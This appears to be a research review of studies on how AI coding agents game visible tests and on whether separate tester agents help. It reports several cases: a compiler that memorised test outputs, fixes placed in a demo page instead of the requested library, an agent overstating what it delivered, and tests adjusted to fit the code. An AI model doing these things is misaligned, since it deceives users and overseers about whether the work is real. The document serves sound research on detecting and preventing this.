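Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied widely. Longer programs had larger gaps between visible and held-out results. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. The fit is loose (R² of 0.21), so length doesn't reliably predict the gap in any single run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long programs do worse because the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests.

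Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps on average, but every model had some gap. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since replaced.

#### The compiler that memorised its tests

One task was to build a C compiler, which translates code in the C language into machine instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the computer, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each C program in the table and produced code that printed the saved output. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

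Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A separate search program kept the table instead because it compared versions only by their visible scores. A developer who looked only at those scores would have made the same choice.

#### Is the whole gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". The name suits the memorised compiler, but they found that such deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure, which they accept was not deliberate, was a database with separate code for each kind of query. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows didn't recognise columns from a joined table.

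A case study in SpecBench shows that a gap can arise without any gaming of the visible tests. It used a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. Nobody had developed the compiler against SpecBench's tests, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from tests that require a compiler to reject invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The 299 held-out tests included 61 of these, while the 46 visible tests checked features such as arithmetic and loops. The gap could have been larger, because 150 of the held-out tests came from a public collection that the compiler's developers had already used.

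Showing the agent some tests that combine features narrowed the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. The database result is less reliable than it looks because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points.

### Newer models and different kinds of held-out tests

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap with fourteen newer models on engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. It scored each result on speed, cost or accuracy instead of counting passes. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, the agents' work scored an average of 18 points higher on cases the agents had been able to use than on held-out cases.

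The average depended strongly on how the two sets of cases were related:

| Visible cases | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the held-out cases | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points |
| Different from the held-out cases by design | 23.8 points |

On five of the nine tasks in the first group, the gap was at most 3.1 points. Agents' work can therefore hold up well on unseen cases that resemble the visible ones.

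Cheating explains little of the gap. Cole and colleagues looked for cheating in all 2,912 runs and found attempts in 38. However, it is hard to draw the line between cheating and legitimate work. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol had to make the interpreter for a small version of Python faster, but it concentrated on speeding up the practice programs. This broke no rule, but the result wasn't what an engineer would want.

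The agents overestimated their held-out scores by an average of 21 points. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour and told some of them to check every change against the visible cases. Those agents scored no better than agents given a neutral instruction, probably because the extra checks tested the same things as the earlier ones. These findings are a good reason to have someone other than the coder supply the final tests.

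Visible tests are still useful for choosing between attempts. When Cole and colleagues picked the one with the best visible score from eight attempts, its held-out score was 6.4 points higher than that of a random attempt. That was about half the improvement they could have had by picking the one with the best held-out score.

### When the tests change what the agent builds

A program can also pass both sets of tests and still not be what the customer requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to take an on-screen data table built with React and rebuild it with Angular. Both are toolkits for building web pages. Users of the table can select rows, sort them and resize columns. They told the agents to write a library, a set of reusable parts that other developers could put into their own pages, and explicitly not to write a single demonstration page.

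The test oracle was a set of 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A library doesn't appear in a browser by itself, so the tests needed a demonstration page that used it. Agents with access to the tests could run them as often as they liked. They saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

The study used GitHub's Copilot coding agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. The agents had no access to the tests in one condition, access in another, and access with a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal" in the third.

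After each run, Ma and colleagues checked whether the demonstration page really used the library for four functions: selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. Each row covers three runs, so it has 12 checks.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions missing from the library or unused, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
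| With a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
| With a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 6 |
| Without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| Without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 10 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. With the tests, they almost always reached a near-perfect score, but in seven of the twelve runs at least one function worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration page. In twelve cases, the library also contained its own version of the function, which the page never used. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing those versions with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests, which gave the same results. When they did the same to a resizing function that the page did use, the number of resizing tests passed fell from 29 to 17.

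In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had delivered reusable parts along with sorting, selection and resizing, but it had put everything into one 1,758-line file, with no library.

#### Why access to the tests had this effect

An agent without the tests had no need for a demonstration page, and none of those six runs produced one. An agent that wants to run the tests must build the page first, and every failure then appears there. The agent can tell from a failed test's name which behaviour to fix, but not whether the fix belongs in the library or on the page. The quickest way to pass the test is to put the fix on the page. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the software that runs the tests.

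The same thing could happen at the car park. Suppose the operator wants a `fee` function that the website and the payment machines can share, but all the tests go through the website. An agent could write the price rule into the website and leave `fee` empty. The tests would pass, but the payment machines would have no prices. Held-out tests that go through the website would pass too, so the gap would be zero. To catch this, the tester needs a small program that calls `fee` directly.

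When Claude had the tests, it also left out work that they did not measure. In each of its three runs without the tests, it produced a file needed to publish the library and ten or eleven files of its own tests. It produced neither in its six runs with the tests.

Ma and colleagues don't regard this as reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. But the agents satisfied the check without delivering what the customer asked for, which fits the broad definition of specification gaming.

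#### How far the result can be trusted

Ma and colleagues discuss several threats to their conclusions:

- The libraries from the runs without tests had no demonstration pages, so the researchers wrote one for each. An early version of one page supplied behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered the score from 170 to 148. They estimate the remaining error at one to eight tests per run, which is much less than the 33 to 74 tests those runs failed.
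- The two sets of instructions for agents with access to the tests differ in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the warning.
- Copilot treats the two models differently, with its own settings and instructions for each. The results compare two products and do not show that one model is more prone to this behaviour than the other.
- Two agents and one task are enough to show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

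Agents with access to the tests, unlike the others, also received a ready-made set of the original's demonstration pages, which may have drawn their attention to the page instead of the library. The run with 161 passes is evidence against this. In that run, GPT-5.5 had both the pages and the tests but never ran the tests, and it delivered a library without a demonstration page.

### Keeping scenarios outside the codebase

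Some companies now apply the idea of held-out tests to their daily work. The best-known example is StrongDM, which makes security software for managing access to computer systems. Its co-founder and chief technology officer describes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) how the company's AI team began in July 2025 with the rule that nobody would write code by hand.

The agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns `true` to pass a narrow test. The team therefore began to write *scenarios*, which describe what a user does from start to finish. In a car park scenario, for example, a driver might arrive on Friday evening, leave on Sunday and pay at the exit. The team often stored the scenarios outside the codebase, and McCarthy compares them to the data that researchers hold back when they train a model.

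A language model judges the results. StrongDM's software contains agents that may behave differently on each run, so the team measures *satisfaction*, the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, rather than a simple pass or fail. If the weekend driver's payment goes well in 18 of 20 runs, satisfaction for that scenario is 90%.

The team built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs, so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real services or paying to use them. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, people still design the specifications and select the scenarios, but they don't write or review the code.

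*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a follow-up from a member of the team, advises developers to keep the validator out of the coding agent's reach. It also advises them to strengthen the scenarios when software passes them but behaves wrongly, instead of adjusting the agent's instructions until that one run succeeds.

McCarthy gives no defect rates and no comparison with ordinary tests, so his account shows that a company uses this method but not how well the method works. He also writes that the scenarios are "often" outside the codebase, but doesn't explain what stops the agents from reading them. The comparison with held-back data is also weakened because StrongDM's agents keep working until the software does well on the scenarios. Researchers normally use held-back data only at the end, because work guided by the results of a hidden test can become fitted to that test.

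### How repeated feedback reveals hidden tests

Suppose the car park operator has the cashier's list of fifty stays and, after each attempt, tells the coder how many its function got wrong. The coder submits a function and learns that 12 fees are wrong. It then changes only the fee for a 90-minute stay, from $6 to $3, and submits again. If 13 are now wrong, the coder knows that the list contains a 90-minute stay and that the expected fee is $6. With enough attempts, it could build a lookup table of the expected fees without reading the list.

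This can happen without the coder planning it. If it makes many small changes and keeps those that improve the score, some will help only on the fifty stays in the list, so the score will rise faster than the function improves.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a formula for how misleading the score can become. It measures feedback in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the coder has received *k* bits about *N* hidden tests, then with 95% confidence the measured pass rate exceeds the true one by no more than

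*r* = √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*N* )

The true pass rate here is the rate over all the cases from which the operator drew the tests at random. For ten reports, the formula gives these limits:

| What each report contains | Limit with 50 hidden tests | Limit with 500 hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| No reports, one final run | 19 points | 6 points |
| Whether all the tests passed | 33 points | 10 points |
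| How many tests passed | 66 points | 26 points |
| Whether each test passed | None | None |

In the last row, the formula gives more than 100 points, so the score guarantees nothing. Adding tests doesn't help there, because each new test also adds one bit to every report.

These are worst-case limits, and an ordinary coder will usually inflate its score by much less. But Gallego also proves that if programs can recognise individual test inputs, a coder that deliberately exploits the reports can inflate its score at the same rate, up to a constant factor.

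#### Limited reporting

Judging by the table, reporting less each time or reporting less often would slow the leak. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web services, does both. Agents can run the final hidden tests a limited number of times while they work. They learn only whether the service passed and, if not, whether it failed during the build, startup or tests. This helped agents fix some failures but did not make the benchmark easy. One task showed the drawback of such short reports, as an agent gave up after its ninth failure although it had attempts left.

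A failure report's content can matter more than its length. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two experiments in which agents tried to improve a program that identifies passages in recordings of Quran recitation. In the first, the failure report included the expected answers. For the second, the researchers removed the answers and set aside 107 recordings, which they scored themselves after each run.

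#### Rotation

A team can also replace the hidden tests from time to time. In the formula, *k* counts only what the coder has learned about the current tests, so a new random set resets it to zero. The team can then show the old tests to the coder.

The drawback of rotating test sets is that someone has to write each new set and find the right answers. Scores from different sets are also hard to compare, because one set may be more difficult than another. A team that can't rotate sets regularly can at least keep one set back and run it only once, at the end.

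Rotation and short reports are of little use if the coder can learn the hidden cases another way. Gallego had three models repeatedly revise programs for graphics processors, keeping each version that ran faster on the visible settings, and used a held-out setting as the final check. Three of the twelve specifications for one set of tasks accidentally revealed that setting, and some models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, the special code disappeared. On the held-out setting, one program had run at 2.31 times the original's speed, but its replacement ran at only 0.68 times the original's speed.

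A coder can also guess hidden cases that follow an obvious pattern. Some of the models had tuned their programs for sizes that are powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024, and Gallego's tests exposed this only because they used other sizes, such as 192 and 1,536. For the same reason, the car park's hidden tests should include a stay of 1,987 minutes as well as one of exactly two days.

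## Does a separate tester make the code more often correct?

A separate tester probably makes the code correct more often on hard problems, but no experiment has yet distinguished the effect of separating the roles from the effect of adding a second model or doing more work.

Correctness is also a separate question from gaming. If the car park's coder forgets that the second day has its own maximum, a tester who tries a two-day stay will expose the mistake. Fixing it improves the function but doesn't show whether the coder would cheat on a test it couldn't pass. Less cheating can also come with less correct code. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

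### How agents' own checks fail

Finite element analysis calculates how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. A faulty finite element program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers, so good checks matter. In a November 2026 study, Hamdi and colleagues gave models 17 finite element programming tasks, each with a detailed description, and compared the finished programs with reference solutions.

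Six models attempted every task five times in each of two setups. *SimpleAgent* lets a model run Python code and submit its work, and little else. *OpenHands* is a full coding agent with files, a command line and a web browser. In 249 of the 1,020 runs, the agent checked its code, accepted it and submitted it, but the code was wrong. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the reasons into six groups, which can overlap:

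| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Runs | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 182 | 73.1% |
| The agent relied on general properties that wrong code can also have | 175 | 70.3% |
| The tests and the code shared an error or an unchecked assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent adjusted a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 15 | 6.0% |
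| The tests were too lenient to detect real errors | 11 | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. Checks of general properties are weak for a different reason, which is that incorrect code can also pass them. In the car park example, one might check that a longer stay never costs less than a shorter one. An incorrect function that charges $2 an hour would pass that check, as would the correct price rule.

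Three language models sorted the failed runs. They agreed on every label in only 104 runs, so a fourth model decided the other 145. Nobody sorted the successful runs, which may have had equally thin tests, so the 73.1% doesn't show how many failures better coverage would have prevented.

Adjusting a test and writing a lenient one, the weaknesses closest to gaming, are among the rarer ones. Most of these agents simply checked their work badly. A separate tester could help with shared errors if it reads the description differently, but it might make the same mistake and test only a cube. The orchestrator can catch changes made after the last test without a second agent, by rerunning the tests on the final version.

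### Adding a tester

Hamdi and colleagues then added a second agent to SimpleAgent. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the code and GPT-6 Astra tested it, or the other way round. Both agents received the task description, and each had its own conversation history. The coder could run its code at most three times before handing over a version.

The tester could run the program but not read its source. It kept its tests from one version to the next, so it could notice if a fix broke something that had worked. It could also rewrite or remove tests. The coder saw the names of the failing tests and the tester's written feedback, which could explain a fault and suggest a fix. Only the tester could submit the program.

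In one run, Fable wrote a program for rubber-like materials that matched a known solution almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable used Astra's feedback to correct one formula, which left four failures. Astra then tested what happens when the whole boundary of an object moves by the same distance. The inside should move with it, but it didn't, and Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark's own checks.

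The main measure in the study, *Pass³*, estimates the chance that three attempts at a task all succeed. It is the share of all groups of three runs in which every run succeeded. With five runs per task, a task scores 100% if all five succeed, 40% if four do, 10% if three do, and zero otherwise. *Pass@3* estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Both measures are averages over the 17 tasks.

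| Setup | Successful runs, of 85 | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one answer, no tools | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, one answer, no tools | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, SimpleAgent | 73 | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, OpenHands | 72 | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |

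The better pair solved 15 tasks in all five runs, one in three runs and one in a single run, which gives a score of (15 + 0.1) / 17, or 88.8%. The best single-model result was 79.4%, which Fable reached without running any code, so the pair leads by 9.4 points. No single agent with tools scored above 78.8%.

The tester helped much more when Astra was the coder. Astra's successful runs rose from 70 to 79, while Fable's rose from 74 to 75. Fable's Pass³ still rose by more than five points because its failures fell on fewer tasks. Alone, it failed 11 times across four tasks, and with a tester it failed ten times across three. This helps a user who needs the program to work every time on a given kind of task, but Fable still wrote almost as many wrong programs.

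Only the tester could submit, so the tester had approved every wrong submission. Pairs made wrong submissions in 16 of their 170 runs, and 15 of those 16 runs were on the same two plate-bending problems. This fits the earlier joint-error calculation, in which two authors often fail together if some requirements are hard for both.

### A second model, more work or separation?

The pairs had three advantages over Fable and Astra working alone. They could run and revise code, they combined two models, and the tester worked in a separate context. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and it can't show how much each contributed.

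Much of the gain could come from running and revising code. Neither Fable nor Astra was evaluated alone with tools, but other models were, and some improved greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol's Pass³ rose from 52.4% to 72.4% in OpenHands, the same 20-point gain as Astra made with Fable as its tester. In SimpleAgent, which the coder–tester setup is based on, the six models' changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 39.4.

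There is no sign in the cost figures that the pair won simply by spending more than other agents. With Astra as the coder, the 85 runs cost $65.72. The same number of runs with Claude Opus 5 cost $38.54 in SimpleAgent and $74.15 in OpenHands. Fable and Astra cost about twice as much per token (the unit of text that providers charge for) as Opus, so the pair may have processed no more text than Opus did in SimpleAgent. This comparison is rough because input, output and reused text have different prices. Hamdi and colleagues give no cost for the reverse pair.

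The second model probably mattered too. In a separate part of the study, 15 models wrote tests without running any code. A test counted as successful if it accepted the reference program and rejected the faulty programs prepared for it. Astra scored highest, at 82.6%, while Fable, the best coder, scored only 49.9%. Yet the pair did better with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, although their individual results favoured the opposite arrangement.

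The pairs differed by four runs out of 85, which may be chance. Fable may instead have helped mainly through its written feedback. A tester that understands the problem better than the coder can explain how to solve it, and the coder then benefits from a second programmer as much as from independent tests.

The study also included no pair of contexts from the same model, so it provides no direct evidence about the effect of separation alone.

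### AgentCoder

Separate testers predate most of today's coding agents. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used one agent to write a short program, another to write tests, and a plain script to run them. The tester worked from the task description without seeing the code, and was told to cover ordinary cases, edge cases and very large inputs. The script sent error messages back to the coder until the tests passed or the attempts ran out.

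With GPT-4 in both roles, AgentCoder solved 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks, whereas GPT-4 solved 67.6% from a single prompt. That gap includes the benefit of repeated attempts. A more useful comparison is with CodeCoT, an earlier method in which the model writes the tests along with the code. These are the results with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, on a similar set called MBPP, and on versions of both with additional tests:

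| Benchmark | CodeCoT: code and tests together | AgentCoder: separate tester |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 79.3% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval with more tests | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| MBPP | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| MBPP with more tests | 63.0% | 89.1% |

The methods score almost the same on the original benchmarks, but AgentCoder is 8 and 26 points ahead on the versions with more tests. We would expect this gap if a tester in a separate context thinks of cases that the coder overlooked. Huang and colleagues argue that code biases the tests written right after it in the same conversation. Konstantinou and colleagues later found the same bias when they measured how many faults such tests detect.

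However, Huang and colleagues took CodeCoT's results from the CodeCoT paper instead of running both methods under the same conditions. The methods differed in their prompts as well as their contexts, so part of AgentCoder's lead may come from its detailed instructions to the tester.

Dividing the work doesn't guarantee good tests. With GPT-4, MetaGPT, a system with five agents, produced correct tests for HumanEval 79.3% of the time. AgentCoder's figure was 89.6%, so about one test in ten was still wrong.

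### Do agents need to write tests at all?

If agents' tests hardly affect whether the code is right, it matters less who writes them. Chen, Peng and colleagues examined this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), using the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. When models could decide for themselves whether to write tests, they differed widely in how often they did. GPT-5.2 fixed 71.8% of the bugs and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking fixed 63.4% and wrote new test files for 97.6%.

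Such differences between models don't show what tests contribute, since a weaker model may need them more. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the instructions. They told two models to write new test files and two others not to:

| Model | Instruction | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Change in input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
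| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in bugs fixed was statistically significant. Kimi processed half as much text and fixed 13 fewer bugs, which some teams would accept. But the study doesn't show that the tests were useless. Kimi's results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2 in the share of bugs fixed. The agents could also run the project's existing tests and try out code without saving a test file, and some wrote new test files despite being told not to.

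The test files contained far more commands that print a value than assertions that check one, which helps explain the small effect. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote about 20 print commands and 5 assertions for each bug it fixed with the help of test files. These agents were largely using their "tests" to see what the program did. This can be a sensible way to find a bug, but it leaves the agent to judge whether the printed value is right.

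The same agent wrote the code and the tests in every run, so the study is only weak evidence against a separate tester. It is stronger evidence against adding tests without checking their quality. Tao and colleagues' results support this, since a small model fixed fewer bugs with tests from a second copy of itself and more with tests from a stronger model.

### The cost of tests that nobody can correct

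Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against giving the coder a fixed set of tests. TDD-Agent, their single agent that writes tests first and then revises both tests and code, had to fill in 455 missing functions from eight Python projects, and the projects' own hidden tests judged the results. Yu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
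|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the code once, without tests | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Writes tests, then the code, with no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Revises the code without tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Writes tests first, then revises only the code | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Writes tests first, then revises both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Freezing the tests lowered the share of correct solutions by 2 to 11 percentage points. For GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, frozen tests gave slightly worse results than no tests. The likely reason is that some of the first tests were wrong.

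This is a problem for any team that locks its tests, but less so for one that only has different agents write the tests and the code. In the frozen version, the tests came from the same conversation as the code, and nobody could correct them. Hamdi and colleagues' tester could revise its own tests after seeing how the program behaved. An arbiter can also send a bad test back to the tester. Yu and colleagues didn't try either arrangement, so their results support correcting tests but don't show that the coder has to correct them.

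Their remaining failures show the weakness of letting one agent write both the code and its tests. Most of the wrong functions passed the agent's own final tests, because the code and the tests both missed something the project required. In less than 10% of the failures, the agent spoiled correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarded a good test to keep bad code. Yu and colleagues think the main problem was that the agent did not fully understand the task and the project.

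### Asking an agent to check itself independently

A simpler option is to tell a single agent to test more carefully. Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* compared 26 versions of a prompt and four longer sets of testing instructions, or *skills*. The task was to implement the Zstd data-compression format in Rust, and hidden tests checked the result. GPT-5.6 Sol did the task 80 times with each version at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

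The prompt with no testing instructions did better than average. The instruction to use test-driven development did worse, although it roughly doubled the number of tests. Agents given that instruction had a failing test before they wrote much code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of the 160 runs without it. But many of the tests were too easy. For example, one part of Zstd splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, a test that would pass even if the program mixed them up.

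Several of the instructions called for a form of independence, but agents rarely provided it:

- *Differential testing* compares the outputs of separately written programs. No agent wrote two complete versions, and agents often put the same bug in both of the parts they compared.
- An instruction to audit the finished code led to an audit in 152 of 160 runs, but usually in the context that had produced the code. The agents often repeated their original mistake.
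- Luu's own skill told agents to work out difficult results again in a fresh context. It had the highest score of all, but agents almost never followed that part of it.

In 42 of the audit runs, the agent started an independent agent, and those runs scored worse than the others. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing separation, but the agents chose when to ask for help and, as Luu points out, may have done so when the work was already going badly.

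These results suggest that if a team wants a separate tester, the orchestrator should start one instead of leaving the decision to the coder. They don't show whether such a tester would help. Luu warns against reading much into the ranking of the prompts, since many differences were small and agents used most techniques badly. A smaller trial on an email protocol, with 40 runs per prompt, gave similar results.

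Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, argues that someone who has written or read a program knows which parts are complicated and can aim the tests there. A tester with only the description has to guess. In the parking function, the code that divides a stay into days deserves several tests, but a tester who sees only the price rule can't tell how the coder wrote that part. However, reading the code can also lead a tester to copy the coder's mistakes. Having one agent list the risky parts and another work out the expected values might avoid both problems.

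### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether separation itself helps, researchers would need to vary the context and the model independently:

| | Tests written in the coder's context | Tests written in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | One agent writes both the code and the tests | A second session of the model writes the tests |
| Different model | Another model takes over the coder's conversation to write the tests | Another model writes the tests from the description |

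Comparing the columns shows the effect of a fresh context, and comparing the rows shows the effect of another model. Hamdi and colleagues' single agents with tools belong in the top left cell and their pairs in the bottom right, but the two groups used different models. The coder should be the same model in all four cells, and the experiment should be repeated with the models' roles reversed, because Hamdi and colleagues' results depended so much on which model wrote the code.

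Several other things would have to stay the same:

- **Computation.** Each setup should use the same amount in practice, since an equal upper limit means little if one setup stops early. The single agent could spend what it has left on more tests or another attempt. Hamdi and colleagues also call for a comparison with equal computation.
- **Feedback.** If a separate tester can explain how to fix the code, its advice may matter more than its tests. Reporting only which requirement failed would limit this.
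- **Corrections to tests.** Every setup needs the same opportunity to repair a wrong test. Otherwise the experiment would measure the harm of frozen tests, as Yu and colleagues did.
- **Acceptance.** The orchestrator should rerun the final tests on the exact version that the agents submit, with or without a separate tester.

Hartman's planned experiment with Consort would keep the model fixed but change the whole framework at once, so it couldn't isolate the tester's contribution.

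Such an experiment would also need to be much larger than the finite element study. An 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise in the success rate from 90% to 95% would require roughly 430 runs per setup, even if all the runs were independent. Hamdi and colleagues had 85. Repeating the same 17 tasks 25 times would provide enough runs, but adding more tasks would be better, because a tester that helps with plate-bending problems may not help with other kinds of code, such as a parking fee calculator.

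Hidden tests would measure correctness. To measure cheating separately, the researchers could add some impossible tasks to each setup and count how often the coder passes them. A separate tester might raise the success rate on ordinary tasks without changing that count.

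## Does separation still work when both roles are trained?

Separation can still work in training if the tester gets more reward when the code fails. If both roles are rewarded when the code passes, two models can become as lenient as one model that grades its own work. The research so far suggests that one model can do both jobs, as long as it gets no reward for writing code that passes its own tests.

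In *reinforcement learning* from test results, a model writes several programs for one task, and the training software runs each against a set of tests. The reward might be the share of tests that a program passes. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make programs that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, regardless of how each program got its score. If one of eight attempts at the car park's `fee` function is a lookup table and gets the top score, training makes lookup tables more likely on the next task. Deployed models do special-case tests, and this is one way they could have learned to.

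Training requires many good tests, which take people a long time to write, so researchers also train models to write them. The model that writes the tests then has its own reward.

### One model, two rewards

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, warn of *self-collusion*, in which a model that writes both the tests and the code sets itself easy tests. The rewards in their own method show how this could happen. Let *P* be the share of the tests that the code passes. Let *V* be the share of the tests that are valid, which means that they run, don't repeat each other and expect the right answer. When there are no earlier tests to take into account, the rewards are:

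coder's reward = *P*

tester's reward = 0.5*V* + 0.5(1 − *P*)

Suppose the code passes every test in a set that covers only stays under half an hour, and half the tests in a harder set that includes stays of several days. All the tests in both sets are valid.

| Tests | *V* | *P* | Coder's reward | Tester's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

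A separate tester gets a higher reward for writing hard tests than easy ones (0.75 against 0.5). A single model trained on the sum of the coding and testing rewards would get more for writing easy tests (1.5 against 1.25), because its coding reward would rise by more than its testing reward would fall.

Changing the balance between validity and difficulty doesn't help. If validity has weight *α* and difficulty has weight 1 − *α*, the sum is

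*P* + *αV* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *P*) = (1 − *α*) + *αV* + *αP*

This rises with *P* for any *α* above zero. When *α* is zero, the sum is always 1, so neither set gives the model an advantage.

This example assumes that the two rewards are added together. Code-A1 gives each answer its own reward, and its training method compares tests only with other tests, so hard tests would score better even if one model wrote everything. The assumption better fits an agent that writes the tests and the code in one session and gets a single reward for the whole session.

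Separate agents can also become lenient if the reviewer's reward favours approval. *PROVE* (2026) analyses a game in which an agent can accept work that comes without evidence. If the work is right with probability *p*, the average reward is 10*p* for accepting it and 10(1 − *p*) for rejecting it, so accepting is better whenever *p* is above one half. The model in the game solved 86–87% of its tasks, so accepting is worth about 8.6 and rejecting about 1.4. Agents that learned from this feedback drifted towards accepting everything. A tester rewarded for predicting whether the code is right would have the same incentive.

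### How Code-A1 trains two opponents

Code-A1, published in March 2026, trains a coder and a tester with opposed rewards. Both start as copies of the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and their weights then change separately. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The coder writes eight solutions to a programming question.
2. For each solution, the tester reads the question and the code and writes eight sets of five tests.
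3. The training software runs every test on a solution that it already knows to be correct. It throws out tests that crash or repeat another test. If only the expected value is wrong, it corrects the value and keeps the test, but the tester gets no credit for validity.
4. The software runs the coder's solutions on the remaining tests and on the *Mistake Book*, a store of tests that earlier solutions to the same question failed.
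5. The software calculates the rewards and updates both models.

Once the Mistake Book has tests for a question, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored and the new tests, so it can't score well by fixing a new bug while reintroducing an old one. The tester has to write tests that are harder than the stored ones, because the second half of its reward now depends on 0.5(*H* − *P* + 1) instead of 1 − *P*, where *H* is the coder's pass rate on the stored tests and *P* is its pass rate on the new ones. If the coder passes 80% of the stored tests, this value is 0.6 when it passes 60% of the new tests and 0.4 when it passes all of them. A test leaves the Mistake Book after later solutions have passed it often enough.

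Fixing the number of tests also prevents gaming, because a tester that could choose the number might submit a single safe test or flood the coder with guesses.

In one question, the coder had to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without listing any set twice. Its solution passed the supplied tests and those the tester wrote before training, but it listed duplicates when the same number occurred several times. After training, the tester tried lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

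Code-A1 shows the tester the code, although Konstantinou and colleagues found that models detect fewer faults when they have seen the faulty program. Its setup differs from theirs because the tester gets more reward for breaking the code, and because a known solution supplies the right answers, so a wrong answer copied from the program into a test can't mislead anyone.

#### Results

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with two other ways of training the coder. One used a fixed set of tests from the training data. The other, *self-play*, had a single model write the code and the tests. The scores are averages over three sets of Python tasks:

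| Model size (billions of weights) | Before training | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

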